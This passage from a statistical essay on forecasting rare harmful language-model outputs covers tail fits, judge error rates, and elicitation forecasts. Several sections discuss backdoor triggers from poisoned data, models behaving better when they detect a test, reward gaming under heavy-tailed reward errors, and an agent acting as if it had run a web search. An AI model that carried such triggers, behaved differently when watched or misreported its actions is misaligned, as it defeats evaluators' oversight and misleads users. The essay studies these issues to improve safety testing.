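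The plots from the previous section help with that choice, but the tester should also read the exceedances. Zhou scored the outputs of four models by how improbable a judge model found the text. The highest-scoring outputs were oddities such as a stray end marker, a block of JavaScript in the middle of a sentence and stilted instructions about font colours. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for every model, whether the exceedances were the top 5%, 3% or 1% of outputs. Raising the threshold does not help if several unrelated kinds of text have the highest scores. Zhou suggests using a score that targets one type of content, or a tail model that allows for a mixture.

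### A score with enough distinct values

With the five-level StrongREJECT judge and a threshold of 0.5, the only possible excesses are 0.25 and 0.5, so the tester would be fitting a smooth curve to two distinct values. The judge also cannot score any output above 1, so there are no higher scores to extrapolate to.

A continuous score solves part of this problem. The tester can record the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict instead of the verdict itself, or average the scores of several judges. If a classifier turns an internal number into a score between 0 and 1, the internal number is usually the better choice, because scores can pile up at 1. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by extrapolating elicitation probabilities. Asking a judge for a score from 0 to 100 may not help much if the judge mostly answers 70, 80 or 90.

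### A score that still tracks harm at the extreme

An estimate of how often outputs score above 10 is useful only if outputs above 10 are catastrophic. A judge may rank the severity of ordinary outputs quite well but be unreliable among the highest-scoring ones. Zhou quotes three texts that a toxicity classifier scored within 0.003 of one another: a murder threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted quarrel on a bus or taxi. All three were full of swearing, which seems to be what the classifier detected. A judge scoring instructions for a weapon might similarly reward detail and a confident tone, although the harm depends on whether the instructions work. Experts can check the judge's ranking by ranking a sample of the top-scoring outputs, but they can't check scores higher than any in the sample.

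Even a judge that only has to say yes or no makes mistakes, and these put a floor under the rates that it can measure. Write θ for the true failure rate, r for the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of outputs flagged = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest. They point out that if θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

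Rarer failures make this much worse. Suppose θ = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻⁴, and the judge catches every real failure. In a billion outputs, it flags about 1,000 real failures and 100,000 harmless outputs, so about 99% of the flags are false alarms. A perfectly safe model would get almost as many flags, about 100,000 instead of 101,000. If the false alarms get high severity scores, they also spoil an extrapolation, because a GPD fitted to the highest scores then mostly describes the judge's mistakes.

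If we know r and f, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate r and f from a labeled sample. When failures are rare, f must be estimated very precisely. In the example, the tester needs to know f to within about 10⁻⁶ even to keep the error in the estimate down to the size of θ itself. That takes about 100 million outputs that people have confirmed to be harmless (since √(10⁻⁴/10⁸) = 10⁻⁶). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and that reusing r and f for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both.

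It takes much less work to have people read only the outputs the judge flags. In a test of 100 million outputs, they would read about 10,000 false alarms and 100 real failures, which a small team could do. This removes the false alarms but does not recover the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents handling transactions that found only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If we knew that a judge caught exactly 20% of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n outputs without a flag would be 15/n, compared with 3/n for a judge that catches every failure. Without human labels to establish that percentage, zero flags give no upper bound.

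### Deployment inputs like test inputs

Test prompts often don't resemble real ones, and models can distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9 to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its severity scores in testing will follow a different distribution from those in real use.

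One remedy is to test on real traffic. Testers take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been an estimated 2.5-fold or so.

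These behaviours were common enough to count, and a close match in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of a close match in the far tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that two input distributions can be as close as we like by two standard measures of distance and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough. The gap may come from a group of prompts too small to affect either measure. It also grows if people deliberately choose prompts that cause failures.

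Another option is to estimate the probability under an artificial prompt distribution that anyone can reproduce, rather than under real traffic. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by drawing random numbers and mapping them to tokens through another model's vocabulary. They use the same prompt distribution for every model so that they can compare models fairly. But their estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as deployment rates.

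### One process for mild and catastrophic outputs

Extrapolation estimates the probability of catastrophic outputs from the frequency of moderately bad ones. This works if both come from the same process. For example, a model's refusals might weaken by degrees, so that it gives many partial answers to dangerous requests for every full one. The partial answers can then be used to estimate how quickly outputs become rarer as they become more severe.

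Suppose a model behaves well on every prompt except those that contain one particular phrase, to which it always gives a catastrophic answer. A random prompt contains the phrase with probability 10⁻¹². Poisoned training data or an unnoticed accident might have caused this behavior. If a user changes one word of the phrase, the model behaves normally, so nobody can detect the danger from near misses.

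Suppose that scores on all other prompts follow the exponential tail from the earlier example, with 5% of outputs above 2 and a scale of 1, and that only a score above 40 now counts as a catastrophe. The chance that a test of 10,000 prompts includes the phrase is one in 100 million. The GPD will almost certainly fit the test scores well, because the ordinary scores do follow it. With the correct parameters, the extrapolated probability of a catastrophe is 0.05 × e⁻³⁸, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the true probability is more than 600,000 times higher.

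In general, if a trigger has probability ε, the tail is a mixture:

P(S > x) = (1 − ε) × P(S > x without the trigger) + ε × P(S > x with the trigger)

In the example, ordinary outputs account for nearly all of this probability up to a score of about 27. Above that score, they are rarer than the trigger, and the curve levels off at 10⁻¹². The tester would need around a trillion outputs to see this change. This is consistent with the limit theorem, which describes the excesses as the threshold approaches the highest possible score. A threshold of 30 would isolate the triggered outputs almost perfectly, but the tester has no data above it.

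At a billion queries a day, users would enter the phrase by chance about once in 1,000 days. A developer might accept that rate for many harms, but the figure is no longer valid once someone learns the phrase and shares it.

Schwarzer and Niekum studied a less extreme mixture. They gave a small language model a password to protect, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They forecast the score of the worst deployment prompt as Jones and colleagues do, by fitting a straight line to the highest test scores on a logarithmic scale and extending it, but the forecast was too low.

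The forecasts erred in the same direction on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test set may have lacked a rare kind of prompt, but a single tail heavier than the straight line allows could also explain the error, so the result doesn't prove that there is a second process.

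If the tester can recognise the different kinds of failure, they can fit a curve to each and combine the results, as hydrologists do where both hurricanes and ordinary storms cause floods. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model until its scores on rare prompts fall close to the line. Both approaches need examples of the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum observe that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

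### Why samples alone cannot reveal a trigger

This limit applies to every method that relies on samples. Suppose a safe model and a triggered model answer prompts drawn from the same distribution, and a prompt contains the trigger with probability ε. On each prompt without the trigger, the two models have the same output distribution.

Imagine running both tests side by side. Draw a prompt and give it to both models. If it does not contain the trigger, use the same random numbers to sample both outputs, so that the two outputs are identical. If it does contain the trigger, sample the outputs separately. Each model, considered on its own, still answers exactly as it would in an ordinary test. The two results can differ only if the prompt contains the trigger, so they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. For n independent prompts,

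P(both models give identical samples) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nε

A statistical method gives the same conclusion whenever it is given the same sample (and the same random numbers, if it uses any). The probability of any given conclusion therefore differs between the two models by at most nε, which is 10⁻⁸ for ε = 10⁻¹² and n = 10,000. With these values, a method that raises the alarm in 99% of tests on the triggered model must also raise it in at least 98.999999% of tests on the safe one.

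The samples from the two models are identical with a probability of about 37% when ε is 1/n and 5% when ε is 3/n, which matches the rule of three. Recording severity scores or token probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't change this, as long as the two models agree on them whenever the trigger is absent. Access to the weights would give the tester more information, but a model could store the trigger phrase as a hash.

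Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this argument into a minimum error. Let δ be the probability of the trigger in deployment, which may be much higher than its probability ε in testing, and let L be the extra harm per triggered query on a scale from 0 to 1. Then every estimator has an average error of at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ⁿ

on one of the two models. If the phrase from the example became popular and appeared in one query in 1,000, with L = 1, the error would be at least 0.00025, or 250,000 failures in a billion queries. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves a related result about the total probability of all outcomes that a sample has not yet included. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably estimate this total to within a small percentage.

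### What could justify the smoothness assumption?

Someone who extrapolates can accept the proof but reply that it omits an assumption they make. Peaks over threshold assumes that the tail is smooth, following a single generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) from the threshold to the catastrophe level. This assumption rules out the triggered model, and a sample can reveal differences among the remaining candidates. I think this reply is logically sound, but the extrapolation then depends entirely on whether the assumption holds.

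 The question then is what evidence could support smoothness for a particular behaviour in a particular model.

The most direct evidence comes from testing forecasts on held-out data. A tester can fit the curve to 10,000 outputs, predict how bad the worst of 10 million will be, and then sample 10 million to check. Success supports the assumption only over that range, since the model with the trigger would almost certainly pass the same test.

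Testers can learn more about the mechanism by taking a prompt that caused a catastrophic output, changing its wording a little at a time, and tracking the severity score. A gradual decline suggests that mild and severe failures share a cause, while a sudden drop to harmless answers is more consistent with a trigger. Sharp differences between paraphrases, such as those for Phi-4, are a warning sign but don't prove that the method's assumption fails. The method needs a smooth distribution of scores across all prompts, which can exist even if neighbouring prompts get very different scores.

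Deployment records provide a similar check. The assumption gains support if severe incidents with earlier models came after milder ones and occurred at about the rate the curve predicts. A severe incident with no milder ones before it is strong evidence against the assumption. Knowing where the training data came from also gives a developer better grounds for ruling out a planted phrase.

The smoothness assumption is most plausible for gradual failures, such as refusals that hold under some wordings and fail under others. It is least plausible for planted triggers and for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Any near misses from such a model would appear only after release.

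## What happened when these methods were fitted to language model scores?

Few researchers have fitted tails to the scores of language model outputs, and most of them wanted to describe or compare models rather than forecast severe outputs. In the most careful attempt, a study of toxic text, Zhou tested whether the shape parameter ξ reveals differences between models that simpler statistics miss, and found none. The false positives in the study are more useful to a tester than this main result.

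### Four models and five checks

Zhou used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one completion for each of 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic language. A classifier called Detoxify scored each completion from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the text is toxic.

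Before the 30,000-prompt runs, Zhou set out five checks that a pair of models must pass before a difference in ξ counts:

- The models have similar mean scores. The 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within ±0.10, on the transformed scale described below.
- They have similar average scores in the worst tenth of their outputs, within ±0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
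- The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the GPD for either model.
- Moving the threshold up or down by two percentage points changes each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that passes still counts as different only if the confidence intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The two similarity checks are included because ξ isn't needed to tell that one model writes more toxic text than another. They require positive evidence that the models are alike, since an ordinary test may find no significant difference only because there is too little data. Each of the other three checks exposed a false result, but these two did not.

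### A difference that vanished with more data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent input words inside Qwen, to see whether disturbing a model changes its tail. Each condition had 100 exceedances, the top 5% of outputs. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise, and the GPD passed the fit test in every condition. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009 compared with 0.28 in the pilot.

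The standard error formula shows that a difference of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. With 100 exceedances and ξ around 0.8, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 and their difference has one of about 0.25, so 0.28 is only slightly more than one standard error. The 95% intervals in the pilot (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) also overlapped widely.

### What a ceiling at 1 does to the shape

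The larger run's estimates of ξ were also misleading. On the raw scores, they ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across the four models, which would indicate a very heavy tail. A GPD with positive ξ has no upper limit, so the fitted curve gave some outputs a toxicity probability above 100%. The fit test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01.

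Zhou's remedy was the logit transform,

s′ = ln(s/(1 − s))

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale the GPD passed the fit test for all four models at the top 1%, and the heavy tails were gone.

| Model | ξ, raw scores, top 5% | ξ, logit scores, top 1% | 95% interval, logit scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
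| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 |

Zhou blames the ceiling for both kinds of distortion. In Mistral-Nemo's top 1%, 14% of the scores were above 0.9, and a proof sketch in the paper shows that such a pile-up pushes the estimate towards −1. That accounts for the −1.01 but not for the large positive values, which seem to come from the change of scale itself. Suppose the logit scores have an exponential tail with scale σ. Then, for the raw score S,

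P(S > s) is proportional to ((1 − s)/s)^(1/σ)

When s is far below 1, this is nearly s^(−1/σ), a heavy tail with ξ = σ. When s is close to 1, it is nearly (1 − s)^(1/σ), a bounded tail with ξ = −σ. If σ is about 1, a tester will therefore find ξ near +1 at a low threshold and near −1 at a high one, much as Zhou did for Mistral-Nemo. Most of the raw exceedances were far below 1. In the Qwen pilot, the worst tenth of the outputs scored only about 0.02 on average.

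So ξ depends on the scale of the score as well as on the model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing the best of several candidate answers, uses a transform with the opposite effect. It replaces a reward r that cannot exceed 1 with 1/(1 − r), which turns a bounded tail into a heavy one. Changing the scale doesn't change the probability of an event, since a score above 0.999 is the same event as a logit above 6.9. But a GPD may fit the tail well on one scale and badly on the other, so a tester who extrapolates needs a scale on which it fits. No transform can restore distinctions that the classifier failed to make among its highest scores.

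### A positive result at one threshold out of five

Zhou then compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale, counting the top 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of outputs as exceedances in turn. At 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair showed a difference at the other four thresholds, so the apparent difference depended on the choice of threshold.

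The stability check removed Qwen's estimate because it moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed. The published figures suggest that the shift was at the lower threshold, since Qwen's ξ barely changed between the top 3% (0.008) and the top 1% (−0.004).

Zhou had planned to use the top 5% of the raw scores but based the final verdict on the top 1%, the only threshold at which the GPD fitted all four models. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both mean and tail average to be compared. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 needed to count as a difference, and their intervals overlapped. Halving the similarity tolerances left no qualifying pairs, and doubling them gave three, none of which showed a difference.

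This comparison does not quite follow the study's own rules, under which, strictly, no pair was eligible. One per cent of 30,000 outputs is 300 exceedances, fewer than the required 500, and the stability test needs a threshold two percentage points above the 99% point, which does not exist. The negative verdict still holds, because no pair passed all the checks at any threshold, but the evidence that the tails are alike is weak.

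The GPD failed the fit test for every model on Zhou's second score, the improbability of the text, so the shapes were not compared.

### How many exceedances does a comparison need?

The difference between two independent estimates of ξ has a standard error √2 times that of a single estimate, (1 + ξ)/√k. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for k gives the formula behind Zhou's minimum of 1,570 exceedances, mentioned earlier:

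k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

Here Δξ is the difference to detect, and ξ is the approximate shape of both tails. When ξ is near 0, the numerator is about 15.7.

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Outputs per model if the top 5% are exceedances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

With a threshold at the top 1%, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes five times as many outputs, or 157,000 per model. By the same formula, 300 exceedances are enough to detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so Zhou's final comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 0.10.

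The formula gives only a minimum, because Zhou's rule also requires the estimated difference to exceed 0.10. A true difference of exactly 0.10 therefore fails the rule about half the time, however much data there is. In simulations with known tails, pairs with that difference passed at most about 46% of the time. Pairs with a true difference of 0.15 passed 90% of the time with 1,500 exceedances, and pairs with identical tails passed no more than 4% of the time. These simulations are so far the only evidence that the procedure can detect a real difference, because Zhou had no example from real model outputs.

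### What does this imply for extrapolation?

Zhou's negative result is not evidence for or against extrapolation, because Zhou compared the tail shapes of models and never used a fitted curve to predict outputs more severe than those in the sample. Two models can have the same shape parameter ξ and still produce severe outputs at different rates, and a tester could extrapolate accurately for each model using its own threshold and scale.

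Any of the errors that Zhou found would spoil a forecast, though, and the intervals for ξ show how uncertain a forecast would be even without them. For Qwen on the logit scale, with σ held fixed, the best estimate of ξ gives a probability of about 3 in a million that an output scores more than eight scale units above the top-1% threshold. The upper end of the interval gives 32 in a million. At the lower end, the fitted curve stops about 7.5 scale units above the threshold, so the probability is zero. If scores above that level are failures, the expected number in a billion outputs ranges from zero to 32,000.

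### Averaging the worst outputs

For scores like these, Zhou recommends averaging the worst tenth of outputs, a statistic that does not involve ξ and that people in finance call tail value at risk. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares models by the same kind of average at every level, from the very worst outputs to the full set. On a test of following instructions, Flan-T5 came sixth of twelve by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others, but near the bottom when the ranking accounted for how bad its worst answers were.

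A tail average is much easier to estimate than ξ, and it suits comparisons between models. It can't replace ξ in a forecast, because very different tails can have the same average. Suppose the worst tenth of one model's scores has an exponential tail (ξ = 0) with σ = 1, and the worst tenth of another's has a tail with ξ = 0.1 and σ = 0.9. If both tails start at the same score, their averages are equal, because the mean excess σ/(1 − ξ) is 1 for both. But the second model is about 4,000 times as likely to produce an output that scores more than 20 points above that starting score.

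### Why tails matter when a model is trained on a score

An older line of work studies the tail of the errors in a score. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which has learned to predict human ratings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true quality of an output plus an error, and examines whether training improves the quality. A standard safeguard is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's.

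They proved that this safeguard can fail if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose that errors above some high value t have probability q, and that training raises this probability to c/t. The average reward goes up by at least about c, all of it from error. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) × ln((c/t)/q)

If q falls as a power of t, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t increases. The model can then gain any amount of false reward with almost no penalty. If q falls as e^(−t), the logarithm grows about as fast as t, and the penalty stays near c.

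Kwa and colleagues then used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately normal, so their tail was light. The result for random strings of tokens was less clear. The researchers did not measure the errors in the rewards, which would have required knowing the true quality. Their guarantee for light tails also assumes that error and quality are independent, which they think is probably false in practice.

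Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, have since shown that a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, limits the damage from heavy tails because it more heavily penalises making rare outputs common. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied a simpler kind of optimisation, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In their theory, increasing N keeps helping if the errors are normally distributed and stops helping if their tail is exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. In public collections of answers scored by real reward models, they found few cases where a larger N made results worse, all of them in code generation.

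Even normally distributed errors can do harm here if the worst answers have the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues therefore check directly whether the highest-ranked answers are good. Their check uses only the order of the scores, so a logit transform would not change it, but someone has to determine which answers are correct.

### Tail fits to response lengths

Some of Zhou's problems come from using a classifier. *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a GPD to the number of words in GPT-4o's answers to factual questions. A word count needs no classifier, so it isn't capped at 1 and has no false positives. The estimate of ξ still depended heavily on the threshold. It was 0.362 for the longest 5% of 7,356 answers and 0.183 for the longest 3%.

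The two curves had almost the same R², the measure of fit that Jiao and colleagues used (0.9993 and 0.9995). When extended to one answer in a billion, the curve for the longest 5% of answers gives a length of roughly 85,000 words, and the curve for the longest 3% gives roughly 9,300. They chose the 5% curve, which implies that about four answers in the sample should have been longer than 680 words, but the longest had exactly 680. They judged the fit only on the answers they had used to fit the curve.

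The paper also appears to contain a sign error. Jiao and colleagues fitted the distribution for maxima to all the answers, got a negative shape parameter, and concluded that answer lengths have an upper limit. They put this limit at 60.8 words in one condition, although 5% of the answers in that condition were longer than 108.7 words. They used the SciPy software library, whose shape parameter has the opposite sign to ξ. According to SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* page, a negative value means that there is no upper limit. With the sign corrected, the fit agrees with the heavy tail they found with the GPD. In a safety test, the same error could lead evaluators to conclude that a risk has an upper limit when it doesn't.

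### Has anyone checked a forecast of severe outputs?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a GPD to a language model's harm scores and then checked its predictions against more severe outputs held back from the fit. The closest is probably *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which concerns factual errors. Wang had 21 open-weight models answer 10,000 questions, and judge models scored the errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Wang then fitted an exponential tail to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors (scoring 3 or more) on hard questions.

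The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes of the tails were similar for easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96 on average), but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The predictions failed because they did not allow for this change in the input distribution, so they provide little evidence about how far a curve can be extrapolated when the inputs stay the same. The target score of 3 was also well within the scale, so it was not beyond the data.

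Wang also reports that 85 of 210 pairs of models had clearly different tail slopes despite similar error rates. These are differences in scale, because Wang fits an exponential tail, which assumes ξ = 0 and has a slope that depends only on the scale σ. A tail average would also pick them up. The result does not contradict Zhou, who was looking for differences in shape.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tried to estimate the highest score a model could reach on several benchmarks, but dropped the extreme-value fit before making a forecast. On every benchmark, the fit placed the upper limit exactly at the highest score in the sample. If the scores measured harm, that limit would imply that the model could never produce an output worse than the worst one sampled.

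The missing test would not be hard to run. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), written for a competition among extreme-value statisticians, proposes predicting each next-largest value in a dataset from the values already revealed, then comparing the prediction with the actual value. A tester could do the same with severity scores. Angell et al. and Schwarzer and Niekum both tested extreme-value forecasts on held-out prompts, but they extrapolated the probability that a prompt leads to a failure, not the severity of the output.

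## Can the failure rates of individual prompts be extrapolated to a larger deployment?

Two prompts that a model refuses in a test may still carry very different risks. One might elicit a full answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to make a forecast. They estimate the elicitation probability of every test prompt, measure how quickly the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases, and extrapolate the trend to the number of prompts in the deployment.

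### A straight line through ten scores

The tester first converts each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. A prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ scores −2.6, one with p = 0.5 scores 0.37, and one with p = 0.99 scores 4.6. Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts in the input distribution that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

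ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They seem to estimate S at the i-th highest of m scores as i/(m + 1). The paper doesn't give this formula, but Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from one of the plots.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, the tester needs the score Q that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives

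ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

and undoing the transform gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper prints the last line as −(ln n − b)/a, with the wrong sign on b. This is probably just a misprint, because forecasts calculated that way would be absurd.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% start at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴, and that the fitted line passes through both points. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. On a straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, because

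−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

is a power law in n. Here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Forecast worst-query risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 |

With the misprinted sign, the same line would give 0.996 for 100,000 prompts and 0.99 for 1,000 prompts, although the test result for 1,000 prompts was 10⁻⁴.

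The fitted line also gives the other measures of risk. About one prompt in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time, which is the behaviour frequency for τ = 0.5. If the model answers each of 100,000 prompts once, adding up the failure probabilities implied by the line gives about 0.1 expected failures, so the aggregate risk is roughly 10%, six times the worst-query risk. Jones and colleagues calculate aggregate risk by simulation. They draw prompts at random from the distribution, using the test data within the range those data cover and the fitted line beyond it.

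### Peaks over threshold with the shape fixed at zero

A straight line for ln S means an exponential tail. If the line holds above some score u, then

P(ψ > u + y, given that ψ > u) = e^(ay)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0 and σ = −1/a, which is about 0.18 in the example. So the forecast is a peaks-over-threshold estimate on the ψ scale, with the threshold just below the tenth-highest score and the shape parameter ξ fixed at 0 in advance. The fitting differs slightly, since peaks over threshold normally uses maximum likelihood. The "Gumbel-tail method" gets its name from the Gumbel distribution, which is the limiting distribution of the maximum when ξ = 0.

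The transform keeps extrapolated probabilities from exceeding 1. In the example, p rises a hundredfold when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If we extrapolated that trend in p, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of 1, and the worst of a million would have a probability of 100. Taking −ln p moves the limit from 1 to 0, and taking the negative logarithm again moves it to infinity. A straight line on the ψ scale can therefore extend indefinitely without producing an impossible probability. Zhou used the logit transform on toxicity scores for a similar reason.

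Other transforms also remove the limit but give different forecasts. On the logit scale, a straight line through the same two points gives a failure rate of 0.5 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, about 30 times the forecast on the ψ scale. Choosing ψ therefore means making an assumption about how the risk grows.

Linear extrapolation also rules out a ceiling below 1 on the worst-query risk, because on any downward-sloping line the forecast risk approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose a developer adds an output filter that independently blocks 99.9% of harmful answers, whatever the prompt. No elicitation probability can then exceed 0.001, but the forecast will exceed 0.001 once n is large enough.

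### Forecasts for hazardous requests

Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for information about 19 hazardous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without safety restrictions wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit a specific piece of information. The researchers discarded prompts that already contained the answer's keyword, then measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each (the network before its training as an assistant).

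They repeatedly set aside 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and a separate 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the ψ scores of all the test prompts, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
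| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk, hazardous requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, hazardous requests | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, hazardous requests (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The average error was 0.68 lower with tests of 1,000 prompts than with tests of 100. The log-normal error barely changed, presumably because more data mainly improves its fit to the ordinary prompts.

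The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal one. Both figures should be compared with 63%, because the forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. Even a perfect estimate of that level would be lower than the actual maximum that often, rather than the half of the time that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method. The Gumbel-tail method therefore overestimates more than it would appear to if 50% were the benchmark. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin.

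For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of the keyword given the words leading up to it. This probability is much higher than that of the whole sentence, so some prompts crossed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of six, compared with several thousand for the log-normal fit. Even a modest underestimate of the highest scores causes a huge error in estimating how rare a given score is.

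In one application, a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast correctly identified the source with the higher worst-query risk in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the source that was more often correct. When the two risks actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

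### One sentence is not every harmful answer

Most of these results use the probability of one fixed sentence. Researchers can calculate this without generating any text, which made it practical to use 100,000 prompts per substance. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and the probability of one sentence may be a tiny fraction of the probability of all of them. Prompts can also rank differently on the two probabilities, for example if one prompt encourages short answers and another encourages a detailed procedure. Angell and colleagues call this a limitation of the method and suggest using their own estimates of the full probability, which need far fewer samples than brute force.

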